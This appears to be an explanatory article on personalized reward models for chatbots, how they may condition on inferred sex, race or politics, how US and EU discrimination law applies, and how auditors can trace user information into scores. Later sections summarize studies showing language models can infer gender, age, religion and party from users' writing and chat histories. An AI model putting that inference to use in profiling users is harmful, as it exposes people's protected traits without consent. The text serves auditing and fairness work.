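# Personalized reward models that condition on inferred protected attributes: law, evidence and auditing

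## What personalized reward models do and what discrimination law forbids

A reward model gives a numerical score to a candidate answer. Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems use the scores to train the system or to choose among several answers it has drafted. A personalized reward model bases its score on information about the user as well as on the prompt and the answer. Two people can type the same question and get different answers because the model ranks the candidates differently for each of them.

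That information may be a record of past choices or a profile that the user wrote. It may also include the system's guesses about sex, race, age, religion or politics, based on a person's wording or behaviour. A trait that the system guessed and the user did not state is an inferred attribute, even if the guess is wrong. US and European law restrict treating people differently based on several of these traits, so a developer who only wants to give users answers they like can unintentionally come into conflict with that law.

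### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The training data are comparisons. Someone reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, set out the usual recipe, which rests on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model says:

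P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.13 if that answer scored two points higher than the other, and 2.13, about seventeen times as large, if it scored two points lower.

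*PerSPL* (2026), a paper on learning from a few comparisons per user, defines a personalized reward model as a score for a prompt, an answer and a user together. Its predictions concern answers to one prompt for one user, and they depend only on the differences between scores. A developer could add five points to every score that one user's candidate answers receive, and that user would see the same answers. If one person's top answer scored 1.2 and another's scored 0.8, an auditor therefore cannot tell from these scores who got the better advice.

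Developers use the scores in two places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the system produces answers during training, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the system drafts N answers to a live request, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N sampling is easier to examine because a developer can keep the rejected drafts and their scores, whereas after RLHF the preference is built into the system's parameters.

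### Why developers personalize

A reward model that scores answers the same way for everyone works poorly when people disagree. Lee and colleagues give the example of a prompt with a formal answer and a casual one, where user A prefers the formal answer and user B the casual one. A model trained on both users' preferences gives the two answers about the same score, which reflects neither user's preference.

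An uneven split is arguably worse. If 70% of users prefer the formal answer, the shared model does best by scoring it 0.85 points higher, which correctly predicts a 70% chance that a random user will prefer it. But best-of-N sampling shows each user only the top-scoring answer, so everyone gets the formal one, and the other 30% always get the answer they like less.

One leading remedy is to keep several shared scores, for instance one for conciseness and one for formality, and to give each user a personal set of weights on them. The user's reward for an answer is then the weighted sum. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a way to estimate the weights: everyone begins with the same starting assumption, which expects equal weight on each score, and Bayes' rule updates it as the user picks between pairs of answers, with the Bradley–Terry formula saying how likely each pick would be under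 any given weights. (Other systems represent the user with a written profile or past conversations instead.)

How much this helps depends on how much users differ. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) created 60 artificial users with known tastes, who disagreed about 37% of the distinct pairs of answers. A single scoring rule for all users predicted 52% of the choices held back for testing, barely better than chance. A rule fitted to each user's own choices predicted 91%.

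Eldagla and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to two datasets that record real people's individual preferences: PRISM, with feedback from people in 75 countries on value-laden prompts, and Community Alignment, a study in five countries. The personal part of the score did not reliably improve predictions in either dataset. On Community Alignment, removing it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When the team planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a preference that is strong enough. They acknowledge that it could have missed preferences that are weaker or take another form.

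Lee and colleagues did get a small gain on PRISM. Their shared model predicted 60.1% of choices and their best personalized model 61.8%, while two earlier personalized methods scored 60.0% and 59.2%, no better than the shared model. Scarce data is a likely reason for these weak results, since PRISM's users averaged only 5.7 conversations each. But it can't be the only one, because Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even among Community Alignment users with 200 or more comparisons.

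The argument for personalizing is sound, but the measured benefit to real users has been small. A small average benefit could still include a large benefit to a few people with unusual tastes. The size of the benefit also matters legally, because a developer who must justify a practice that burdens one group will need to show what the practice achieves.

When a user has made only a few choices, the estimate also depends heavily on its starting point. Lee and colleagues deliberately let new users benefit from patterns across the whole population. A system can go further and use a group prior, which starts a new user from the tastes of people the system takes to be similar. If "similar" in practice means "also a woman", the system treats that user according to her sex before she has expressed any preference.

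### Protected attributes and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a trait that a given law forbids or restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It omits age, which another statute covers, and it does not list political opinion or height. Whether a trait is protected therefore depends on the law and the setting.

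Disparate treatment is the US term for treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Under Title VII, a stockroom manager who turns women away commits disparate treatment if sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if the manager also had other reasons. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination. Title VII expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

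Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. In the Congressional Research Service's stockroom example, the employer now requires applicants to be at least six feet tall. The rule never mentions sex, but it excludes far more women than men. The applicants must first show that the rule causes this difference, since a statistical imbalance alone is not enough. The employer may then show that the rule is necessary, perhaps because workers have to reach the top shelves. Even then, the applicants can win by pointing to a less discriminatory way to meet that need, such as a step stool. US federal support for the theory is shrinking. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argues that only irrational or arbitrary practices can create such liability. Private plaintiffs can still sue under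 Title VII, an employment lawyer told SHRM in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026).

European law calls the two ideas direct and indirect discrimination. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on sex equality at work, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another in a comparable situation. The other person can be hypothetical, since the definition includes how someone "would be" treated. It does not mention intention. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The argument over the stockroom's height rule would again be largely about whether workers need the height to reach the shelves or could use step stools.

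Two other directives use nearly the same definitions for other traits. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial or ethnic origin, and applies to work as well as education, healthcare, housing and other goods and services open to the public. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and occupation, and it lets member states permit some differences of treatment by age if they are sufficiently justified. All three directives apply to access to "vocational guidance", which is roughly what a careers chatbot offers. It is less clear that Title VII covers a service that only gives advice, because it applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs.

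Which of the two kinds of discrimination is at issue makes a large practical difference. The argument that users prefer the answers they get might help a company justify a neutral practice with an uneven effect. That argument is much weaker against a claim that the system gave someone worse answers because she is a woman.

### A hypothetical careers assistant

Suppose that a company runs a careers assistant. Everything about it here is hypothetical, including all the numbers. A user writes that their contract ends in the spring, that a senior post may open up, and that they don't know what to do. The assistant drafts two answers:

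- Answer A: push for the senior role.
- Answer B: secure a steadier role first.

A personalized reward model scores both answers, and the user sees the one with the higher score. The model holds one number about each user, w, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the user's taste for ambition. This is the smallest form of the weighted sum described above, with two shared scores, ambition and security, weighted by w and 1 − w. Answer A earns 2 points for ambition and none for security, so its total is 2w. Answer B earns none for ambition and 2 for security, so its total is 2(1 − w).

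A leads B by 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2. This lead is positive when w is above 0.5, so the user sees A when w is above 0.5 and B when it is below. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the lead into a predicted probability that the user would prefer A.

| Hypothetical w | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance that the user prefers A | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 31% | B |
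| 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 45% | B |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | tie |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 55% | A |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 69% | A |

The model estimates that the users at 0.45 and 0.55 are both close to indifferent, yet they receive opposite career advice. The users at 0.55 and 0.70 differ more but receive the same advice. A gap in w between two groups therefore changes the advice only if it straddles 0.5, so an auditor can't judge its effect from its size alone.

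The estimate can also change quickly. If the model starts by treating every value of w as equally likely for a new user, its average estimate is 0.50. If the user then chooses a bold answer over a cautious one, with scores like those above, the average rises to about 0.64. A model that instead started women at 0.45 and men at 0.55 would give them different advice on the first question.

Suppose a woman and a man with the same work history ask the assistant the same question, and her w is 0.45 while his is 0.55. He may have picked bold answers in earlier conversations while she picked cautious ones, in which case the assistant has adapted to their choices as a good human adviser would. The system may instead have guessed her sex from her name and given her a lower starting value. Or it may treat phrases like "I was wondering whether" as a sign of caution, a rule that doesn't refer to sex but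 would lower the estimate for more women than men if women used such phrases more often. The first looks like ordinary tailoring, the second like disparate treatment and the third like a possible case of disparate impact, but all three produce the same two values of w. It is also debatable whether she got the worse answer, since taking a steady job first is excellent advice for some people.

This raises the questions of when a difference in w becomes unequal treatment and how anyone would find out. The woman sees only answer B, which seems sensible, and has no reason to suspect that the man got answer A.

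## Tracing how information about the user enters the reward

To find out why the woman got answer B, an auditor has to start with the user representation, which is what the system holds about her. It may be a learned vector, a set of weights, a written profile or past conversations. A personalized reward can be written as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y is a candidate answer and u is the user representation. The published methods differ mainly in what u is and where it comes from, so the records worth requesting depend on the method.

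### A learned vector for each user

The most direct method keeps a table with one row per user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call their version P-RLHF, for personalized RLHF. Each row is a list of numbers with two parts:

e(u) = e₀ + o(u)

Everyone shares e₀, and o(u) is one user's personal offset. Someone who joins after training has no offset and gets e₀ alone.

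One way to get a score is to combine this vector with h(x, y), the reward model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

r(x, y, u) = e(u) · h(x, y) = e₀ · h(x, y) + o(u) · h(x, y)

The last term is the entire personal part of the score, and a developer can print it for any answer. The other version of P-RLHF puts the vector in front of the text as if it were a few extra words. The score then doesn't split into two terms, so the auditor has to run the model once with e(u) and once with e₀ and compare the two scores.

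That comparison is a fair one because of how Li and colleagues train the model. If y⁺ is the answer the user chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the penalty for each comparison is:

−α log σ(r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(x, y⁺, u₀) − r(x, y⁻, u₀))

Here u₀ is an anonymous user, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two halves. The second half trains e₀ to make reasonable predictions for an anonymous user, so that e₀ can serve as a baseline.

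The entries of o(u) have no labels, but a vector fitted to someone's choices may still carry information about their sex. P-RLHF also accepts text about the user, which can state protected attributes explicitly. When Li and colleagues trained on PRISM, they gave the model the participants' sociodemographic details and stated preferences. They also trained a variant without this text. GPT-4o rated the variant's answers at least as good as those of a model without user vectors in 65% of 256 conversation turns, but in only 51% of a smaller sample. Deleting the demographic text would therefore not necessarily end the personalization.

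An auditor should ask for the table of vectors, the shared vector and every text field that the model reads. Removing the text and the offset separately is worthwhile because either could change the answer.

### A latent vector inferred from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) has no table of users. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that reads a few of a user's past comparisons, C(u), and produces a probability distribution over a vector z. The system draws z from that distribution and uses it in the score:

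z ~ q(z | C(u)), and the reward is r(x, y, z)

The vector is called latent because nobody observes it directly. Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over users and comparisons:

log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) − β · KL(q(z | C(u)) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the model predicts the user's choices. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the user's distribution is from p(z), the starting distribution shared by all users, and β sets how large the penalty is for that distance. If a user has made few comparisons, or uninformative ones, their distribution stays close to p(z).

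All users share the encoder, so two people who made the same choices between the same answers to the same prompts get the same distribution. If two users' distributions differ, the cause is in their comparisons, so the auditor should ask for the comparisons first. The developer should also record the mean and spread of each distribution and the value of z drawn for each answer, because a new draw can change the score.

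Poddar and colleagues note that VPL needs no personal information beyond the comparisons, but they also say that z could represent a user's "lived experience", which may well be related to sex, race or religion. The encoder reads the prompts as well as the answers. That is harmless if the comparisons come from a fixed survey, as in the deployed system they picture, where each user would answer two to eight questions from a known set. But if a developer used comparisons from people's own chats instead, a prompt that begins "I'm going back to work after maternity leave" would go straight into the encoder.

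Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can also learn to ignore z and give everybody the same reward function, a failure known as posterior collapse. Their test is simple enough to use in an audit. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons and ran the encoder again. The mean of z roughly changed sign in a working model, as it should for someone with opposite tastes, but hardly moved in a collapsed one. On one simple dataset about pets, VPL worked with a 3-billion-parameter language model and collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter one, so a developer who changes the underlying model can't assume that the method still works.

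### Shared reward directions with personal weights

The careers assistant already uses a small version of this method. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn several reward functions that all users share, R₁ to R_K, and give each user a weight on each:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) · R₁(x, y) + … + w_K(u) · R_K(x, y)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Training finds the shared functions and the weights together from many users' comparisons. For a new user, LoRe freezes the shared functions and fits the weights to that user's few choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum and estimates a user's weights from ten responses.

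In the hypothetical assistant, answer A has shared scores of 2 for ambition and 0 for security, and answer B has 0 for ambition and 2 for security. Suppose one user's weights are 0.61 for ambition and 0.39 for security, and another's are 0.46 and 0.54.

| Hypothetical user | Score of A | Score of B | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.61 | 0.61 × 2 + 0.39 × 0 = 1.22 | 0.61 × 0 + 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 | A |
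| w = 0.46 | 0.46 × 2 + 0.54 × 0 = 0.92 | 0.46 × 0 + 0.54 × 2 = 1.08 | B |

If both users had the same w, whatever its value, they would see the same answer, so the difference between their answers comes only from the weights. To trace why the weights differ, the auditor needs the comparisons that produced each w, the date of each update and the starting value.

In real systems, training finds the shared functions that best predict choices, but it doesn't give them names like "ambition". Someone has to work out afterwards what each function responds to.

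Information about the user can also enter through the prompt, which the shared functions read. Suppose the first user signs the message with a woman's name, and the ambition function now gives answer A only 1.2 points. A's total falls to 0.61 × 1.2 = 0.73, while B still has 0.78, so the user sees B even though w has not changed. An auditor who looked only at the weights would miss this, so the developer should also keep the scores that the shared functions give every candidate.

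### Preferences pooled by group

*Group Preference Optimization* takes the group as its unit. The method, GPO for short, trains a model to predict how much a group would like an answer from a small set of that group's other preferences, C(g):

predicted preference = f(x, y; C(g))

*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) trains a model by splitting each group's recorded preferences in two and using one part to predict the other. After training on many groups, the model can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. A developer can then use these predictions to train an assistant or choose among drafts.

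The formula doesn't determine what counts as a group. If the developer sorts users into men and women, the reward depends on sex by design. If each "group" is one person, GPO is much like VPL, and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a way of personalizing to individuals. The auditor should therefore ask who defined the groups, how a user ends up in one, and whether the user's own choices can ever outweigh the group's.

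Groups can also form without anyone naming them. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, adapt VPL to data that stays on separate devices. Each device has too few comparisons to learn much, so the method builds its starting distribution from those of the others:

p(z) = π₁ · q₁(z) + π₂ · q₂(z) + …

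The system learns the weights π and gives more weight to devices whose preferences look compatible, which creates a group prior without group labels. Koo and colleagues tested it on a conflict between helpful and harmless answers, which is unrelated to demographics. But in the careers assistant, a new woman's starting point could come almost entirely from other women. The developer could detect this only from the weights, and so should save them.

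### Written personas

Some systems describe the user in ordinary language. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, builds the description in steps. A language model looks at pairs of answers the user has already judged, guesses which one the user preferred, and explains why. The method throws away explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this with different subsets and keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user. From these explanations the language model writes a persona, and the method then picks a few past comparisons as examples. The reward is the judgement of a language model that reads all of it:

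r(x, y, u) = judge(x, y; persona(u), examples(u))

An auditor can search a persona for words like "mother" or "retired", but reading only the persona may miss the information that improves the judge's predictions. With a 70-billion-parameter judge on PRISM, the persona alone gave 53.8% accuracy, slightly below the 54.4% of a judge given no information about the user. The examples alone gave 57.8%. The pattern was the same on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots.

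The descriptions are also not very specific to the person, so one that sounds convincing can fit many other people just as well. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched what the participant had said they wanted from an AI system. The best personas matched in 56% of cases, compared with about 46% when the statement came from a randomly chosen participant.

Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, try to keep protected attributes out from the start. They give a language model two answers and ask what sort of user would prefer the first:

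persona = infer(x, y₁, y₂)

Each persona has the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". To limit stereotyping, the personas are meant to describe broad traits such as interests, personality and information needs, and to avoid attributes like race. One persona is a "romantic thinker" who likes poetic associations. GPT-4o rated 91% of the best open model's personas as correct explanations of the preference.

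This sensible precaution removes the most direct route, but the remaining descriptions could still be related to protected attributes. Balepur and colleagues did not set out to measure whether they are. The personas also describe imagined users who would like a given answer, so attaching them to real people is a further step that needs its own check. The auditor should get the instructions given to the persona writer, the comparisons it read and every version of the persona, including any the system has overwritten.

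### Conversation history and stored memory

The reward model can also read the user's past conversations directly, with no summary in between:

r(x, y, u) = r(x, y, H(u))

where H(u) is the history. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns from ordinary conversations and conditions on both the user's long-term history and their reaction to the latest answer. It doesn't require anyone to label pairs of answers. A complaint or a follow-up question can serve as feedback.

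A user's history is the hardest route to trace because it mixes facts that users state about themselves with their writing style, past requests and tastes. If one answer scores higher than another for someone who once mentioned a pregnancy and has often asked for cautious advice, an auditor can't tell from the history alone which of the two affected the score. The auditor has to remove one item, score the same answers again, and repeat this for the others.

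Stored memory reduces the history to short notes. To imitate ChatGPT's memory, Ryan and colleagues had a language model write one to five insights after each interaction and gave the judge the whole list. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on either dataset. A note like "prefers stable jobs" may be something the user said or something the system guessed. Each note should link to the message that prompted it so that an auditor can check. If the system retrieves only some notes for each request, the log should record which ones.

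### Choosing among drafts and training the assistant

A developer can use any of these rewards at answer time, as in best-of-N sampling, or at training time, as in RLHF. This choice strongly affects what an auditor can recover afterwards.

When the assistant answers the hypothetical user with w = 0.46, a good log records both drafts, their scores of 0.92 and 1.08, the value of w and the version of the reward model. The auditor can then score the same two drafts with w = 0.61 and see that A now scores higher. Because only w has changed, this test isolates its effect on the ranking of the two drafts. However, if the assistant read the user's history or memory while drafting, two users' drafts may differ before the reward model scores them, so the log also needs the full text that the assistant read.

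Personalization at training time teaches the assistant itself to react to users. Suppose the careers company trains its assistant with a reward model that favours answer B whenever a user writes "I was wondering whether". The assistant learns to recommend the steadier job after that phrase, and will keep doing so after the company deletes the reward model and every user's w. There are no rejected drafts to examine, so the remaining evidence is the assistant's behaviour and whatever the company kept from training. That should include the reward model, the training conversations with the user information attached, and copies of the assistant from before and after the training.

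Some trained assistants still take an explicit user representation as input. Poddar and colleagues train policies conditioned on z, and Balepur and colleagues train an assistant conditioned on a persona. An auditor can change that input and generate several answers for each version, because the wording varies from run to run.

It may even be possible to recover a reward when no separate reward model exists. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. The trained assistant implies a reward, which they write as:

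r(x, y, u) = β log [π(y | x, u) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the trained assistant gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the original assistant, and β is a training setting. In another hypothetical example, β is 0.1, and for some user training made answer A four times as likely and answer B half as likely. A's implied lead is 0.1 × (log 4 − log 0.5), or about 0.21, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 55% chance that this user prefers A. The calculation requires the original assistant, so a developer who discards it loses this evidence.

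Training can also produce behavior that appears nowhere in the data. Li and colleagues simulated ten people, three of whom always preferred the shorter of two summaries. The trained assistant gave those three people empty answers, although the training data contained none. Empty answers followed correctly from the simulated preferences, but they were useless. This can't happen when the reward is only used to pick among ordinary drafts, because the assistant has already written them. Reading the training comparisons is therefore not enough to predict what a trained assistant will do.

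### Checking whether the user terms predict anything

An auditor could spend weeks tracing a user representation that makes no useful difference. The study by Eldagla and colleagues, whose results for real users came up earlier, contains a good way to check. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits LoRe's personal weights into a part that everybody shares and a part that belongs to one user:

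r(x, y, u) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ(u))

The vector e(x, y) contains 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for the prompt and answer. The columns of V are the shared reward directions, w̄ holds the population's weights, and δ(u) is the user's deviation from them. Setting every δ(u) to zero gives everyone the same reward model, and the resulting drop in accuracy on held-out choices measures how much the user terms contributed.

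Unlike LoRe's, these weights can be negative, so a single direction can represent both people who like formality and people who dislike it. But this also means that individual weights can't be interpreted on their own. Doubling every direction in V and halving every weight leaves every score unchanged, as do some more complicated rearrangements. A developer's report that men and women have the same average weight on the third direction is therefore not reassuring, because an equivalent version of the model could give them different averages. Auditors should compare the rewards that the weights produce.

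Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM has 1,500 participants, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rating the answers at each turn and picking one to continue with. The study used 1,029 of these participants, with a median of only 15 held-back comparisons each. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants. The study used 200 of those with at least 50 usable comparisons in English, whose median was 225.

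On Community Alignment, the user terms changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 (standard deviation 0.0019), or about seven more mistakes in 10,000 predictions, which is indistinguishable from zero. The team also predicted each person's choices using the reward of another person chosen at random. For the artificial users with known tastes, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero.

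The shared part of the model did improve, and on Community Alignment it was 3 points more accurate than the existing reward model it started from. A developer who compared the full personalized model with that starting point would have found the same gain and might have credited it to personalization, but all of it came from retraining on the population as a whole. Ryan and colleagues found something similar. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on PRISM without user information, reached 64% accuracy, against 58% for the best of the three existing personalized methods they tested. The ordinary model had more training data, so the comparison was uneven, but it shows how strong a baseline without personalization can be.

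Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method held the user terms back by penalizing large deviations from the population. They tried nine strengths of the penalty, including zero, and the user terms' contribution stayed within the noise. They also tried the task LoRe was designed for, keeping the shared directions fixed and learning only the weights of 60 new users. With five comparisons per person, personalizing lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%. With 50, accuracy was 66.1%, still no better than treating the new users like everyone else.

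A planted preference in the PRISM data addresses much of another concern, that the method can't find individual preferences at all. The team split the users into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction and added that signal to the data. The method then put 99% of users in the correct group, using about 15 comparisons per user. It would therefore not have missed a preference this strong and simple for lack of data.

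The result conflicts with LoRe's published figures. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, against 62.5% for a shared model, even though new users had fewer than four comparisons each on average. Eldagla and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, which added stray brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers, so the model could distinguish them by punctuation. After they fixed the formatting, accuracy in their own runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, the level of the existing reward model. They say private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the bug affected the published figures. LoRe's formula is still a good way to represent users, but those figures are no longer good evidence that it predicts what users want. An auditor should check the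 raw text that goes into the reward model before relying on any accuracy figure.

The method could have missed weaker or different preferences, and the null result has other limits too. Eldagla and colleagues studied only two datasets and one underlying reward model, and even with artificial users, the method matched only about half of them to their true preferences. The study therefore doesn't show that people's tastes are all alike or that another company's user terms are useless, so each developer has to run the test on its own model with its own users.

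I would still put this test first in an audit, because its result affects how to interpret the later findings. User terms can change what people see without improving accuracy. When Eldagla and colleagues allowed only one shared direction, 13 of 1,000 fitted users got a negative total weight, which reversed all their predicted preferences, but average accuracy barely changed. Similarly, suppose the careers assistant's user terms flip 180 of 1,000 held-back predictions, 91 from wrong to right and 89 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points, although 18% of the predictions have changed. If those changes mostly steer women towards answer B, the company has very little benefit to justify them.

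The test therefore measures two things, the change in accuracy and the share of answers that change. The developer holds back whole conversations so that near-copies of the same exchange don't appear in both training and testing. It then scores the held-back choices with each user's own terms, with those terms set to zero, and with another user's terms. If accuracy and the answers stay the same in all three cases, the user terms have no effect. If the woman and the man still get different advice, the auditor can stop examining w and turn to the prompt, the drafts and the assistant's own training.

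## Checking which protected traits the system can infer

Suppose the auditor finds that the woman's w came from her past choices and conversations, and that nobody told the system her sex. Her sex may still have affected w, because what people write and choose is often related to traits such as sex.

It helps to distinguish three claims. The first is that someone could infer her sex from the information the system holds. The second is that the system represents her sex, meaning that something inside it, such as a user vector, differs systematically between women and men. The third is that the system acts on her sex by scoring answers differently because of it. A system can hold clues to a trait and never use them. It can also give women and men different advice without inferring anyone's sex, as when the careers assistant lowers w for everyone who writes "I was wondering whether". Most published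 studies test what a model can infer, which doesn't show what a deployed system represents or does.

### What people's writing reveals

Long before chatbots, researchers predicted authors' sex and age from their writing, usually with a classifier trained for that purpose. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found that general-purpose language models could do this on request. They gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight traits, including sex, age, place of birth and income. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly names Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of labels overall, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The largest Llama 2 model reached 66%.

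These figures overstate how well the models would do on ordinary profiles. The researchers set the "correct" answers by reading the profiles themselves, and kept only labels they were at least "quite certain" about. That left 279 of the 520 profiles with a label for sex, so the 97.8% applies only to people whose posts made their sex clear to a careful human reader. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details.

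After a commercial tool removed place names and similar information, GPT-4 still identified about 55% of locations correctly, down from 86%.

The eight traits didn't include politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on that trait, using two datasets. The first contained 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. The second contained 1,992 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The team removed the comments from those two forums and had the models guess each person's party from the rest.

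The results are F1 scores. For each party, F1 combines the share of a model's guesses for that party that are right with the share of the party's supporters it identifies. Averaged over two parties of equal size, random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1. A single text evidently reveals rather little about its writer's party. Given one text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while the best conventional classifiers, trained on labelled texts from the same sites, scored 0.615 and 0.585.

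Several texts by the same person reveal more about them than a single text does. The models rated their confidence in each guess, and taking a vote among only the guesses with the highest rating usually worked best.

| GPT-4o's F1 score | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A user's non-political texts, pooled | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts, pooled | 0.750 | 0.829 |

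The score of 0.799 may be too high. When the team divided the data into five parts to compare GPT-4o with conventional classifiers, the same method scored 0.689 on non-political Reddit texts, probably because each part contained fewer texts per user. The best conventional classifier scored 0.619 on the same texts.

Among non-political topics, debates about religion revealed a person's party almost as well as debates about politics (0.742), while sport, music and fashion revealed less. When Lee and colleagues removed every text that resembled political writing, the pooled score on Debate.org was still 0.670. A careers assistant could therefore pick up clues to someone's politics without discussing politics. But the people studied had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum. Many ordinary users have done neither, so their politics are probably harder to guess.

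### Inference from chatbot conversations

People write differently to a chatbot than to an opponent in a debate. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, sex, religion or similar facts, and asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess these traits from the remaining messages. They compared its results with those of XGBoost, a conventional classifier, and with always guessing the most common group. The scores are F1 averages weighted by group size.

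| Trait | Most common group | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age, in four brackets | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The model was much less accurate for some groups than on average. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men. It did not place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. In its explanations, the model often treated technical questions as a sign that the person was a man and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth.

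For half of the men the model classified correctly, its guess was already correct and stable after the first 5% of their history. For women, the median was 20%. The speed for men doesn't by itself show that the model can infer gender from so little history, because a model that defaults to "man" until the history indicates otherwise would also be right about men immediately.

Zaman and Garimella also tested whether the model could infer religion and voting preference for 212 of the Indian participants. It scored 0.71 on religion and 0.52 on voting preference. It scored 0.88 on gender in this smaller group, but 174 of the 212 were men, so guessing "man" every time would have scored about 0.74.

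Inferring traits from a single conversation is harder. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a much more recent model, one PRISM conversation at a time and compared its guesses with participants' self-reported traits. Gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%) were the only two of seven traits on which the model did better than always guessing the most common group. It did slightly worse on age, ethnicity and religion, and far worse on education.

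On gender, the two studies found similar improvements over the baseline, despite their different accuracy figures. Llama's results for the 1,057 ChatGPT users work out at about 76% accuracy, 10 percentage points above the 66% that always guessing "man" would have given. Kimi's 59% accuracy was 9 points above its baseline. Much of the difference between 76% and 59% comes from the mix of people in the two datasets, so accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline.

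Conversations can also reveal health conditions, some of which legally count as disabilities. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guesses about people in 240 synthetic conversations were right 76.5% of the time overall and 80.4% of the time for demographic and socioeconomic traits. However, the model made guesses for only 43% of the possible traits, and traits may be easier to infer for invented people than for real ones.

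### What choices and ratings reveal

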